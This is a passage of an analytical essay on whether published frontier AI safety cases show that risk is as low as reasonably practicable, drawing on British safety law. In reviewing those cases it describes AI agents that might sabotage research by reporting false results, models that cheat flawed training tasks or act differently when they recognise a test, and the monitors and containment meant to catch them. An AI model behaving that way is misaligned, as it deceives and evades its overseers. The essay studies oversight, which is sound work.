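# Why frontier AI safety arguments rarely show that risk is as low as reasonably practicable

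## What it means to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable

"As low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) is a standard from British health and safety law. A person or organisation that creates a risk (the duty holder) meets the standard by taking every further precaution, except those that would take money, time and trouble grossly disproportionate to the risk they would remove. The standard took shape in coal mining and now applies across British industry, including chemical works, offshore platforms and nuclear power stations. The amount of risk it allows varies with the circumstances. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, accepts that an old plant can meet the standard while posing more risk than a similar new one, because safety equipment often costs more to retrofit than to design in.

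Companies that build the most capable AI systems have begun to publish structured arguments that their models are safe enough to use. Most of these arguments are meant to show that risk, or a model capability used as a proxy for it, is below a level chosen in advance. They seldom cover the separate question of whether the developer could have made the model even safer at a cost worth paying.

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model whose abilities are at or near the best yet built. As the technology advances, a frontier model of one year may be unremarkable the next. Developers train these models on very broad data, then discover many of their abilities, including dangerous ones, through testing.

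A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote safety case templates for autonomous systems with machine-learning parts. Their templates use arguments to connect claims about the system to evidence. A top claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the writer splits it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. The writer also records "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a claim, and tries to answer them. One claim in their hazard analysis template is that the analysis identifies all potential controls, which can include precautions that the designers could have taken but did not. But "adequately safe" can mean either that risk is below a limit or that it is as low as reasonably practicable, and a case can seem complete under the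 first meaning without addressing the second.

A safety case sketch is a published illustration of what a safety case might look like. It sets out the main claims and the kinds of evidence that would support them, but leaves gaps that a finished case for a real system would have to fill.

### Edwards v National Coal Board

The test of gross disproportion comes from a lawsuit over the death of a miner, Joseph Edwards, who was a timberman at Marine Colliery. He was walking along an underground roadway when a large mass of material fell from its side and killed him. The cause was a "glassy slant", a hard, slippery surface that does not bind to the rock around it. This one was a fossilised tree, and the trial judge found that no inspection would have revealed it.

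Section 49 of the Coal Mines Act 1911 required mine owners to make the roof and sides of every travelling road secure. An owner who breached this duty could escape liability only by proving that it was not reasonably practicable to avoid the breach. The owner in this case was the National Coal Board, the public body that had taken over the country's mines less than a year before the accident. It had inherited some roads with timber supports and some without. The court had to decide what "reasonably practicable" meant, and in particular whether this depended on cost.

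Counsel for the plaintiff argued that the defence covered unforeseen accidents and outside interference, and that evidence about the cost of labour and timber was inadmissible. The Board replied that the walls had been strong and firm and that nothing had pointed to a defect. It said that if this road needed timbering, so did every road in every mine, which would be an impossible burden. The trial judge found for the Board.

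The Court of Appeal unanimously reversed him in 1949, though all three judges accepted that disproportionate cost could be a defence. Lord Justice Asquith supplied the formula that lasted, holding that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". The owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice, in money, time or trouble, needed to avert it. If there is a gross disproportion between them, the risk being insignificant beside the sacrifice, the owner has discharged the burden of proof. Asquith added that the owner must make this computation before the accident. He was building on Lord Atkin's opinion in *Coltness Iron v Sharp*, a House of Lords case decided a decade earlier about a machine left unguarded for a few minutes during repairs. Atkin had spoken only of disproportion, and Asquith added "gross". Lord Justice Tucker said instead that the greater the risk,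 the less weight cost should carry.

The Board lost because it had never made the comparison. According to CASCAIDr's *Edwards v National Coal Board* (2017), a case summary from a British legal-advice organisation, more than half of the existing roads already had artificial support, but the Board's officials had not considered whether they could reasonably support this one. The judges disagreed about whether to weigh the cost of timbering this road alone or all the Board's roads, but Asquith thought the evidence fell short either way. Tucker said it might have helped to have a plan for securing all the roads, with some areas given priority, and proof that the Board could not reasonably have reached this pit by the time of the accident, but the Board produced neither.

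The court did not find that timbering the road was worth the money, because nobody had offered the figures it would have needed. The trial judge had also rejected a separate claim of negligence, because nobody could reasonably have foreseen the fall. But the Board's duty required it to compare the wall as it stood with the same wall timbered, so a reasonable belief that the wall was sound was no defence.

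### The 1974 Act and the burden of proof

The Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 put the same phrase at the centre of British safety law. Employers must keep their equipment and working methods safe "so far as is reasonably practicable". The Act also protects members of the public whom an employer's activities may affect. In a 1993 case against the trustees of the Science Museum, the Court of Appeal held that "risk" in the section about the public means the possibility of danger, not actual danger. Whether the Act applies to AI developers is a separate legal question.

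"So far as is reasonably practicable" is abbreviated as SFAIRP, but engineers more often say ALARP. *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, a guide for the nuclear industry, calls ALARP the industry's day-to-day term. HSE's guidance for inspectors treats the two terms as requiring the same set of tests, although anyone prosecuting must use whichever phrase is in the relevant legislation. Some practitioners in Australia, which borrowed the wording, hold that the two are different legal tests.

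The European Commission took the United Kingdom to court over the qualification "so far as is reasonably practicable", arguing that a European directive gave employers an absolute duty to ensure workers' safety and that the qualification weakened that duty. The European Court of Justice dismissed the action in June 2007.

The prosecution ordinarily has to prove its case in a criminal trial, but section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires the accused to prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done". The prosecutor therefore does not have to show that some further precaution was worth its cost.

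Within a year of the Act's passage, an MP named Skeet objected to this and asked the government to move the burden of proof to the prosecution (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, *HC Deb 18 February 1975 vol 886 c325W*, 1975). Harold Walker, answering for the government, refused. He said defendants in such cases will already have considered what means are practicable, because their statutory duty required it. His reasoning holds only if duty holders do this work, which the Coal Board's officials had not done. A company that compared its options at the time has most of its defence on file. Otherwise, it must make the comparison after the accident, knowing what happened.

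### How the regulator applies the test

HSE enforces the Act, and its guidance shows how the test works outside a courtroom. Much of that guidance dates from 2001. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its guidelines for inspectors and had moved the old versions to the National Archives. It was also republishing its framework for tolerable risk as web pages, but did not intend to change the principles.

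Inspectors start with good practice, meaning the precautions that HSE already accepts as satisfying the law for a given hazard. For most everyday hazards they go no further, because the people who established the good practice already weighed the risks and costs. A duty holder who wants to do something else has to show that it works at least as well. HSE warns duty holders not to assume that something is good practice just because their whole industry does it.

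For complex hazards and new technologies, there may be little or no relevant good practice. The duty holder follows what exists, then considers whether anything more would reduce the risk. The presumption is that the duty holder will take any further measure that would. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"*, written for its new staff, stresses that this is not the usual balancing of costs against benefits, in which a measure goes ahead only if the benefits are larger. A measure can be compulsory even if it costs more than its benefits are worth, unless the cost is grossly disproportionate. How far cost may exceed benefit before the disproportion is gross (the disproportion factor) depends on the size of the risk.

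The same document gives two deliberately easy cases. Spending £1 million to spare five employees bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending the same amount to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly required. Real decisions mostly fall between those, and HSE says there is no simple formula for deciding them.

Where several options pass the test, HSE expects the duty holder to choose the option, or combination of options, with the lowest residual risk (the risk that remains after the measures are taken), so long as its cost is not grossly disproportionate. HSE says the law does not allow a duty holder to accept a less protective option merely because it is significantly cheaper.

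Some risk remains even when a duty holder has done everything reasonably practicable, and HSE tells its staff to expect that accidents will sometimes follow. A duty holder's accident record therefore does not prove whether it complied with the law. HSE also tells its staff that companies do not have to match a very high standard just because a few others have adopted it.

### Three bands of risk

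British regulators do use limits. They set them alongside the duty to reduce risk, in a framework that HSE developed for nuclear power stations in 1988 and later extended to other hazards. The full account is in HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which divides risk into three bands. For the risk of death to an individual, these figures mark the boundaries:

| Band | Yearly risk of death, workers | Yearly risk of death, public | Consequence |
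|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 1 in 1,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | The activity may not go ahead, whatever its benefits, unless the duty holder brings the risk down or there are exceptional reasons |
| Tolerable if ALARP | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million | Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | The activity may go ahead if the duty holder keeps the risk as low as reasonably practicable and reviews it periodically |
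| Broadly acceptable | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in a million | HSE would not usually press for more, but the duty to take reasonably practicable measures remains |

The tolerability limit separates the top band from the middle one. The limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers, and applies where people bear a risk for the benefit of society as a whole. HSE has a further limit for accidents that kill many people at once. At a single major industrial site, an accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. HSE derived that figure from the risk ministers had judged just tolerable around the installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. HSE cautions that the criterion may not suit quite different dangers, such as a burst dam or a crowd crush in a stadium.

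HSE calls all these numbers guidelines, to be read with common sense, and says the upper limits "rarely bite". Most industries are constrained instead by the duty to keep reducing risk. In 1999/2000, the annual death rate in agriculture, hunting, forestry and fishing (excluding sea fishing) was 1 in 12,984, about a thirteenth of the limit for workers. In construction it was 1 in 21,438. If the law only required firms to stay under the limit, a building firm could have let its sites become about twenty times deadlier without breaking it.

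The middle band causes the most confusion, because readers can miss that "tolerable" is conditional. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major-accident sites such as chemical plants, describes the band as a region of tolerable risk "but only when those risks are ALARP". Safety engineers have complained that industry gets this wrong. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues describe companies that estimate a risk and then compare it with HSE's published figures. They also point out that risks in the middle region are tolerable only if they are ALARP.

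The duty to reduce risk applies even in the bottom band. HSE treats a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death as extremely small compared with the background risk of death from all causes, which averages about 1 in 100 a year over a lifetime. It would not normally ask duty holders to do more at that level, but it notes that they must still reduce risks wherever reasonably practicable, so a very cheap and effective precaution remains compulsory.

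HSE wanted both a limit on risk and a duty to keep reducing it, because it saw problems with using either alone. A limit gives every individual the same minimum protection, but on its own it pushes regulators towards worst-case assumptions and can lead to spending out of proportion to the safety gained. Weighing the costs and benefits of each measure avoids those problems, but without a limit it could justify exposing people to almost any danger if the activity were profitable enough.

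### A limit is not a comparison

To make a threshold argument, an author only has to estimate the system's current risk and show that it is below a limit. An ALARP demonstration records which further measures the duty holder considered, which it took, and why it rejected the rest, so its author has to compare the chosen design with the alternatives.

In symbols, let *r* be the residual risk and *L* the limit. The threshold argument succeeds if

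*r* < *L*.

Now take any further measure *m* that the duty holder has not adopted. Say that it would cost *c* and would cut the risk by *d*. Let *V* be the money value of removing one unit of risk, and *F* the disproportion factor. The duty holder may refuse *m* only if

*c* > *F* × *V* × *d*,

and this has to hold for every measure refused. (HSE has no set formula for *F*, so the inequality shows the shape of the judgement and does not replace it.) The limit *L* does not appear in the second condition at all. The costs and effects of the missing measures do not appear in the first.

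Two invented chemical plants, each with 1,000 neighbours and the public limit of 1 in 10,000 a year, show how the conditions come apart:

- Plant A poses a yearly risk of death of 1 in 100,000 to each neighbour, and a £100 valve that nobody has fitted would halve it: the threshold argument holds and the ALARP demonstration fails.
- Plant B poses a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000, and the only measure left is a £2 billion rebuild that would bring it to 1 in 2,100: the ALARP demonstration holds and the threshold argument fails.

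At Plant A, the owner can expect about one death among the neighbours every hundred years. Fitting the valve would reduce that to one every two hundred years, and £100 is clearly not grossly disproportionate to that benefit. Measuring the existing risk more precisely would not help the owner, because the dispute is about how much the valve would reduce it. Plant B's owner has done everything reasonably practicable but is still not allowed to run the plant in normal circumstances. Closing Plant B would be a further measure, but the cost of closure could also be grossly disproportionate if the plant's output were valuable enough, and the tolerability limit exists for such cases.

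The two conditions are linked in that *d* can never exceed *r*, because no measure can remove more risk than there is. If the duty holder has shown that *r* is tiny, it can refuse any measure that costs more than *F* × *V* × *r* without studying what the measure would do. A strong threshold argument can therefore rule out expensive measures, but not cheap ones. This requires an estimate of *r*. A developer who has shown only that a model scores below some level on a test of dangerous abilities has no such estimate, and so cannot rule out even the expensive measures this way.

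In some high-hazard industries, the law requires the safety case to include the comparison. HSE says duty holders can often meet this requirement by showing that their controls represent good practice. In other cases, it expects them to compare the cost of particular options with the reduction in risk that each would achieve, though not necessarily in a full cost-benefit analysis. If the proposed design does not reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable, HSE may reject the safety case, ask the duty holder to consider a different option, or use its enforcement powers to stop further work.

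## Checking published frontier safety cases for the argument

To find out whether a published AI safety case includes this comparison, a reader can put five questions to it:

1. What is the top claim, and what limit on risk goes with it?
2. Which further measures does the author name?
3. How much risk would each of them remove?
4. What would each of them cost, or why did the developer refuse it?
5. Who accepts the residual risk?

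The first question covers the threshold argument. The others cover the comparison, and a reader has to be strict about what counts as an answer. Safeguards already in use do not count as further measures, however many the developer describes. A safeguard planned for next year does count, but the developer still has to explain why it can wait. An estimate of the total risk does not show how much any single measure would reduce it. Whoever accepts the residual risk needs the power to stop the work, and most reviewers do not have that power.

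Seven documents published between March 2024 and September 2026 argue, or explain how to argue, that risk is low enough, but none of their main arguments includes a claim about measures that the developer rejected. Five are research papers, one is Anthropic's assessment of its own models, and one is a set of guidelines from OpenAI. The research papers are weak evidence of what a developer would do, because they are sketches that leave things out on purpose. Anthropic's assessment is better evidence because it covers real models.

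A quick first check is to search for "ALARP", "practicable", "proportionate" and "cost". None of these words occurs in the abstracts of the five research papers or in the headings of Anthropic's argument about misaligned models. A Chinese news report on OpenAI's guidelines uses the word for "cost" once, where the reporter predicts that compliance will become more expensive. The search can mislead, because "cost" in a paper about misuse may mean the attacker's cost, and a developer can weigh a safeguard's drawbacks without using any of the four words, as Anthropic did in September 2026.

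### Three papers from 2024

The three papers from 2024 are now dated. They were written more than a year before Anthropic published its first full Risk Report, mostly with weaker models in mind.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, March 2024) is an early framework for companies and regulators deciding whether to train or deploy an advanced AI system. The top claim in a safety case that follows it is that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer defines the unacceptable outcomes, divides the deployment into subsystems, assesses the risk from each and combines the results. To support the claim, the developer can argue that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that control measures would stop it, that it is trustworthy, or that credible AI advisers vouch for it. All four arguments concern the size of the risk. The paper also recommends that reviewers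 read a "risk case", written to argue that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. The two sides would then be arguing about the size of the risk, and both could overlook a cheap precaution.

Seven months later, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explained how a developer could produce a safety case and use it to make decisions. In a short illustration, an imagined developer has to show that its system has less than a 1 in 10 million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 or more people. That limit is 2,000 times stricter than HSE's limit for a major industrial site, though HSE's limit covers accidents that kill as few as 50.

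The developer in the illustration argues that the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried, which is called an inability argument. The developer sets several "red lines" for dangerous capabilities and offers evidence that the system does not cross them. This evidence includes test results, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) and expert advice on where the lines should be. The developer also leaves a margin for a year of improvements in how people prompt the model and build tools around it. Once the system uses up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

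The safeguard in place is an AI assistant that watches for suspected violations of the usage policy and reports them to a member of staff. Anyone with a free online account can use the model, so an identity check before access is an obvious further measure. Under the inability argument, however, the developer has no reason to consider one, because it does not matter who uses a model that cannot do serious harm.

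Whether the developer could refuse the identity check on cost grounds depends on how many people the event might kill. For illustration, this example values preventing one death at £2 million, uses a disproportion factor of 10, and assumes the developer has shown that the risk is no higher than the limit. If the event would kill 1,000 people, expected deaths are at most 0.0001 a year, and the developer could refuse any measure costing more than £2,000 a year. If it would kill 10 million, expected deaths could be as high as one a year, and the developer could have to spend up to £20 million a year on a measure that removed the whole risk. The same limit applies in both cases because it covers any event that kills "1,000 or more".

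Buhl and colleagues put the burden of proof on the developer by saying that reviewers should assume the system is unsafe until they see convincing arguments that it is safe. Section 40 of the 1974 Act also reverses the burden, but it requires the accused to prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, whereas the developer in the illustration has to prove only that risk is below the limit. The paper gives a risk threshold as one example of a safety objective, so a developer could add ALARP as a second objective within the same structure. In the paper's model process, the developer writes the case, an independent third party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator decides whether to accept the risk.

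In November 2024, the UK AI Security Institute, a research organisation inside the British government, published a more specialised template. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Buhl, Korbak and colleagues, 2024) covers offensive cyber capabilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Its top claim is that a model lacks the capabilities that would pose an unacceptable cyber risk. The developer lists ways in which the model could contribute to an attack, turns each into test tasks, decides how to run the tests and reports the results. Every step is about what the model can do, so if the model fails the tasks, the case is complete and the developer has not had to consider any safeguard.

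### Two sketches from 2025

By 2025, researchers were also writing safety cases for models that could do serious harm. The developer of such a model has to rely on safeguards or on the model's honesty, so one might expect these safety cases to discuss other options more.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer arguing that its safeguards reduce the risk from an AI assistant to a low level. Red-teamers try to get past the safeguards, and the developer estimates how much effort this takes. It then uses an "uplift model" to calculate from this estimate how far the extra effort would deter people from misusing the assistant. The developer keeps updating the estimate after release, so it can respond if someone finds an easier way through.

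That paper comes closer than the others to measuring the benefit of an extra safeguard, though it uses the method for a different purpose. Suppose red-teamers need 10 hours to defeat the present safeguards and 40 hours once the developer adds another check. The developer could run the uplift model with each figure and subtract one result from the other to find the risk that the new check removes. If it also knew the check's cost, it would have both sides of the ALARP comparison. But the main argument ends once risk is low, so the developer never has to run the model a second time.

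Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. During training, a second AI system points out flaws in the agent's answers, which is meant to teach the agent to be honest. The top claim is that the agent will not take actions that could lead to egregious harm, although it is able to. Four claims support it:

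- The agent has become good at the debate game.
- Being good at the game means that the agent is mostly honest.
- The agent will not become much less honest while in use.
- The company can tolerate some errors in the work it gives the agent.

A comparison with other measures would be most useful for that last claim. How many errors the company can tolerate depends partly on its own precautions, such as whether a person repeats one in a hundred of the agent's experiments or one in ten. To support the claim, the company has to show only that its present rate of checking is sufficient, but an ALARP demonstration would also have to show that the cost of more checking was grossly disproportionate to the sabotage it would catch. The paper also identifies several open research problems, but the company is not refusing to take a measure if nobody yet knows how to build the technique.

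### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for training, a stage that the earlier papers mostly leave aside. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and a grading system rewards good results. Ideally the documentation would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that AI developers will find it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

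In the news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), Bu Shuqing writes that OpenAI was already putting the guidelines into practice internally. The technical part has three headings. Under alignment training, staff and AI agents look for flawed training tasks that a model could cheat on, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test. Under containment, the company secures the isolated environments in which models run, attacks them continually to find weaknesses, and keeps tamper-proof records of what its agents do. Under monitoring, the training run pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert by its deadline.

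The operational rules are more unusual. Once the safety case is ready, someone from another team writes an objection report, which identifies flaws in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to reply. Then the case goes to senior leaders, including the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom can veto the run. The senior leader responsible for the run is accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident, and OpenAI takes this into account in performance reviews. Internal oversight bodies can see the documents, and auditors get enough access to check them. If a new problem, such as a security flaw, might invalidate the case, OpenAI must immediately activate a plan to pause every affected run.

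OpenAI also has rules for investigating serious cases of misaligned behaviour. Researchers have to look for the root cause by experiment, for instance by removing one part of the training and seeing whether the behaviour goes away. The company publishes its conclusions when the investigation ends and tells affected third parties as soon as possible.

The guidelines are clearer than any of the research papers about who accepts the residual risk. Bu reports who reviews the case, who can stop the run and who is responsible afterwards. The guidelines also include many precautions that a training team should take, but none of the rules in Bu's account requires the team to list the precautions it rejected or estimate what they would have achieved. The objector assesses the risk independently, but only for the run as a whole.

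OpenAI could close much of this gap by also asking the objector to name the precautions that the training team left out. The team already has to reply in writing, so it would have to explain each omission, and a leader could make approval conditional on one of the missing precautions. Currently, a leader can veto a run for any reason but may approve one without having seen the alternatives.

The list of precautions could still be useful in an ALARP demonstration. OpenAI describes its guidelines as best practices that reflect what it has learned so far. If other developers and regulators accepted the guidelines, they could become good practice for frontier training, though a developer would still have to consider further precautions.

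OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version of its policy on severe risks, uses a phrase that sounds closer to ALARP. The company promises not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized". Minimising a risk means making it as small as possible, but "sufficiently" allows the company to stop at a level it considers acceptable. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders approve or reject them, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. Each rejection is a decision not to take a further measure, so a record of the rejections and the reasons for them would be a good start on an ALARP demonstration.

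### Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic publishes the closest thing to a finished safety case. In its first Risk Report, in February 2026, the company aimed to assess how much catastrophic risk its models posed, given their capabilities and "the measures we have in place". This wording leaves out measures the company could have taken but did not.

The next edition, Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), is 186 pages long and covers misaligned models, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. *making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong post, points out that the misalignment argument is the most formal of these. Anthropic divides that argument into eight numbered claims and then gives an overall assessment of the risk. Each claim is about how likely harm is, how well existing safeguards would contain it, or whether the company has thought of the right dangers.

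In its *System Card* (2026), published with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, Anthropic raised its overall rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It said recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain, but it still released the models. If both ratings count as acceptable, the change makes no difference to a threshold argument. It would matter for an ALARP demonstration, because a measure that halves the risk prevents more expected harm when the risk is higher, so Anthropic would have to reconsider measures it had previously found too expensive.

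In the same system card, Anthropic makes a plainer threshold argument about biological and chemical weapons. It judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model has not reached the next threshold, which is being able to replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic therefore gave Fable 5.1 the same biological safeguards as its predecessor, Fable 5. Although Anthropic was unsure whether the model had reached that threshold, the summary of this decision does not mention whether stronger safeguards would have been worth their cost.

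The company also sets its own thresholds, and in the August report it updated those for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. Moving a threshold can change the result of a threshold argument even when the model stays the same, but it does not affect whether a particular safeguard is worth its cost.

Anthropic is also becoming less certain about its estimate of the risk. The August report covers an unreleased system called Model 2, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than in earlier ones. Anthropic explained that its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in its models' abilities. Rejecting an expensive safety measure because the total risk is tiny becomes harder to justify as Anthropic grows less certain about its estimate.

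Several people and bodies check the work. Anthropic reviews models before using them internally, and the August report includes a review by Claude, the company's own AI model, of the risk assessment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which underlies these reports, has a section on external review. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, to request such a review and approve the choice of reviewers. These arrangements help test whether the risk is low, but none of the eight claims is that a particular person has accepted the remaining risk.

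The table gives the results for the main line of argument in each of the seven documents. It does not cover every passing remark.

| Document | Top claim and limit | Further measures named | Risk each would remove | Cost, or reason for refusal | Who accepts the residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, 2024 framework | Catastrophe is unlikely | None | None given | None given | The company or regulator making the decision |
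| Buhl and colleagues, 2024 illustration | Under 1 in 10 million a year for an event killing 1,000 or more | None | None given | None given | A board or regulator |
| Buhl and colleagues, 2024 cyber template | The model lacks capabilities that pose unacceptable cyber risk | None | None given | None given | Not part of the argument |
| Clymer and colleagues, 2025 misuse example | Safeguards reduce misuse risk to a low level | None | None given, but the uplift model could estimate it | None given | Not part of the argument |
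| Buhl and colleagues, 2025 debate sketch | The agent will not take actions that could lead to egregious harm | None | None given | None given | Not part of the argument |
| Anthropic, August 2026 misalignment argument | Risk is low | None among the eight claims | None given | None given | Not among the eight claims |
| OpenAI, September 2026 guidelines | No fixed top claim | Required precautions only | None given | None given | Senior leaders, each with a veto |

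Some safety researchers, including Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, have asked whether the field needs to start again from first principles.

### Weighing outside the main arguments

Developers do consider further measures, and sometimes what they cost, but the evidence is scattered.

The best example is in the September system card. Anthropic uses classifiers, which are programs that screen requests and block dangerous ones, to limit what Fable 5.1 will do in cybersecurity. Because the model is more capable than the last one, Anthropic chose "a wider safety margin" and accepted that the classifiers would block some harmless requests. Anthropic did weigh safety against inconvenience here, but to demonstrate ALARP it would have to compare its chosen setting with a stricter one and show how many more attacks the stricter setting would stop and how many more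 harmless requests it would block. Anthropic also lets all users of Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities. Blocking this would be a further measure, but Anthropic gives no reason in that passage for allowing it.

OpenAI's additional safety monitoring increases the computing power needed during development by 20%, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. If OpenAI later refused a measure that needed only 1% more computing power, it would have to show that the measure would reduce risk very little, because it has already accepted an increase twenty times as large for monitoring.

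Outside reviewers can also suggest measures. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's February report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. METR said the argument had missed the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it, but did not object to how Anthropic presented the evidence. The review also has a heading for "risk reduction recommendations", which none of the seven main arguments has. If Anthropic published a reply to each recommendation, with a cost or a reason for every refusal, readers would have part of an ALARP demonstration.

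By April 2026, Anthropic had completed at least one such study, an internal report on how changes to its data retention policies could improve its safeguards. An ALARP demonstration for its models could include the options from that report, with the reasons for adopting or rejecting each.

A failure that Anthropic disclosed in August shows what the company can miss without a systematic search. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the conversations were with contractors who help train its models. Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and it raised its rating of the risk as it stood in February from "very low" to "low". It said the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

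Anthropic may be right about that, and its February rating may have been wrong by only one step. But anyone who had listed every place where people could use the models, and checked which safeguards applied in each, would have found a further measure, because the filters already existed. Anthropic may have had a good reason to leave them off, since contractors sometimes have to test dangerous requests, but it would have had to write that reason down. The Next Web also quotes the company as saying that the discovery made "other, similar issues" more likely.

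### Where the missing claim would go

Anthropic's misalignment argument is the best one to work through, because it is about real models and its structure is explicit. Its eight claims in the August report are, in shortened form:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they are hiding.
2. Expected harm from known misalignment is low.
3. Severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere, and that Anthropic has not noticed, is very unlikely.
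4. Expected harm from unknown severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts is low.
5. Safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from known misalignment or from the context-dependent kind.
6. Safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent one from unknown misalignment that affects everything.
7. Anthropic has considered the right threats.
8. The risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

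If all of these are true, the risk is low and Anthropic has made its case. But a reader still cannot tell whether Anthropic could have reduced the risk further at a reasonable cost.

Claim 7 concerns the completeness of a list of dangers, so it does not supply the missing argument. Anthropic could identify every way a model might cause a catastrophe and still overlook a precaution against one of them. The templates by Bloomfield and colleagues include a claim that is closer to what Anthropic would need, which is that the hazard analysis has identified all potential controls.

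Nor should the missing claim go underneath "risk is low" as a ninth supporting claim. There it would serve only as more evidence that the risk is low, and Anthropic could drop it whenever the other eight were strong enough. It has to stand beside the existing conclusion, with both of them under a new top claim:

- **Top claim:** the models are safe enough to use as planned.
  - **Existing conclusion:** the risk from misalignment is low, supported by claims 1 to 8.
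  - **Missing claim:** no further measure is reasonably practicable.
    - Anthropic has looked for further measures against every threat it identified.
    - It has estimated how much risk each refused measure would remove.
    - The cost of each refused measure is grossly disproportionate to that reduction.
    - A named person with the power to stop the work has accepted the risk that remains.

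The existing claims suggest where Anthropic should look first. It considers safeguards "likely" to prevent a catastrophe in claim 5 but only "somewhat likely" in claim 6, so there may be more room for improvement against misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive. Under claim 5, it also argues that a catastrophe is less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from its own internal use. If so, withholding Model 2 from customers would remove much less of this risk than restricting how employees use it.

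Another of Anthropic's supporting arguments is about irreversible catastrophes. Monitoring that happens after a model has acted is of little use against these. An appendix to the report divides Anthropic's safeguards into this kind of monitoring and "blocking interventions", such as classifiers that can stop an action before it happens.

Suppose the blocking classifiers cover only some of Anthropic's internal work. Extending them to the rest would be a further measure. To estimate the benefit, Anthropic could plant simulated attacks in the uncovered work and compare how many the classifiers stopped in time with how many the present monitoring did. It would then have to judge how likely a real attack was. The drawbacks would include the computing power used, the hours employees spend waiting, and the harmless actions the classifiers block by mistake. Anthropic could measure all of these in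 a short trial.

The trial might show that the classifiers would stop almost nothing that other safeguards miss and would slow every engineer in the company. Anthropic could then decide not to adopt them and publish a short entry with the detection rates, the hours lost and the name of the person who made the decision. An outside reviewer who thought the simulated attacks were too easy could challenge the published detection rates.

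## Why developers argue to a threshold, and what critics say

Safety engineers and AI researchers have criticised frontier safety cases, and the company policies behind them, on several grounds. Four critical works from 2025 and 2026 mention further measures, but none makes the lack of an ALARP demonstration its main criticism, so they do not amount to a movement demanding one.

### Justifying a finished model

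The most explicit critics are Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering and law at the University of York. They mainly object that developers wait until they are about to deploy a finished model before arguing that it is safe. In aviation or nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system and keep it up to date until they retire the system. The York researchers write that a frontier AI system counts as safe "because the developer cannot find issues with the system upon deployment".

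Critics draw a comparison with aircraft engines. An engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as simulated bird strikes are only part of the argument that it is safe. For an AI model, the equivalent decisions include whether to remove material about weapons from the training data, and whether to build a new kind of model at all if people would find its reasoning harder to read.

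These decisions are about further measures, many of which are cheap only at the start. If a developer decides after training that it should have filtered the data, it has to train the model again. Like the owner of an old industrial plant, a developer that starts its safety case at deployment may find that some measures are now too expensive, though they would have been easy to justify a year earlier. Starting earlier makes an ALARP demonstration easier but isn't enough, because a developer could document every decision from first design to retirement without explaining why it rejected other precautions.

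Feakins and colleagues discuss ALARP in one paragraph, to explain how a developer might justify deploying a model that could end human civilisation. Even if the chance is negligible, the harm seems infinite, so no risk assessment could approve the model. Under ALARP, they say, whoever is responsible for the risk might still deploy it if reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate. They do not claim that published safety cases fail to meet ALARP.

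They do show what a record of risk reduction might look like, using a model's knowledge of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons:

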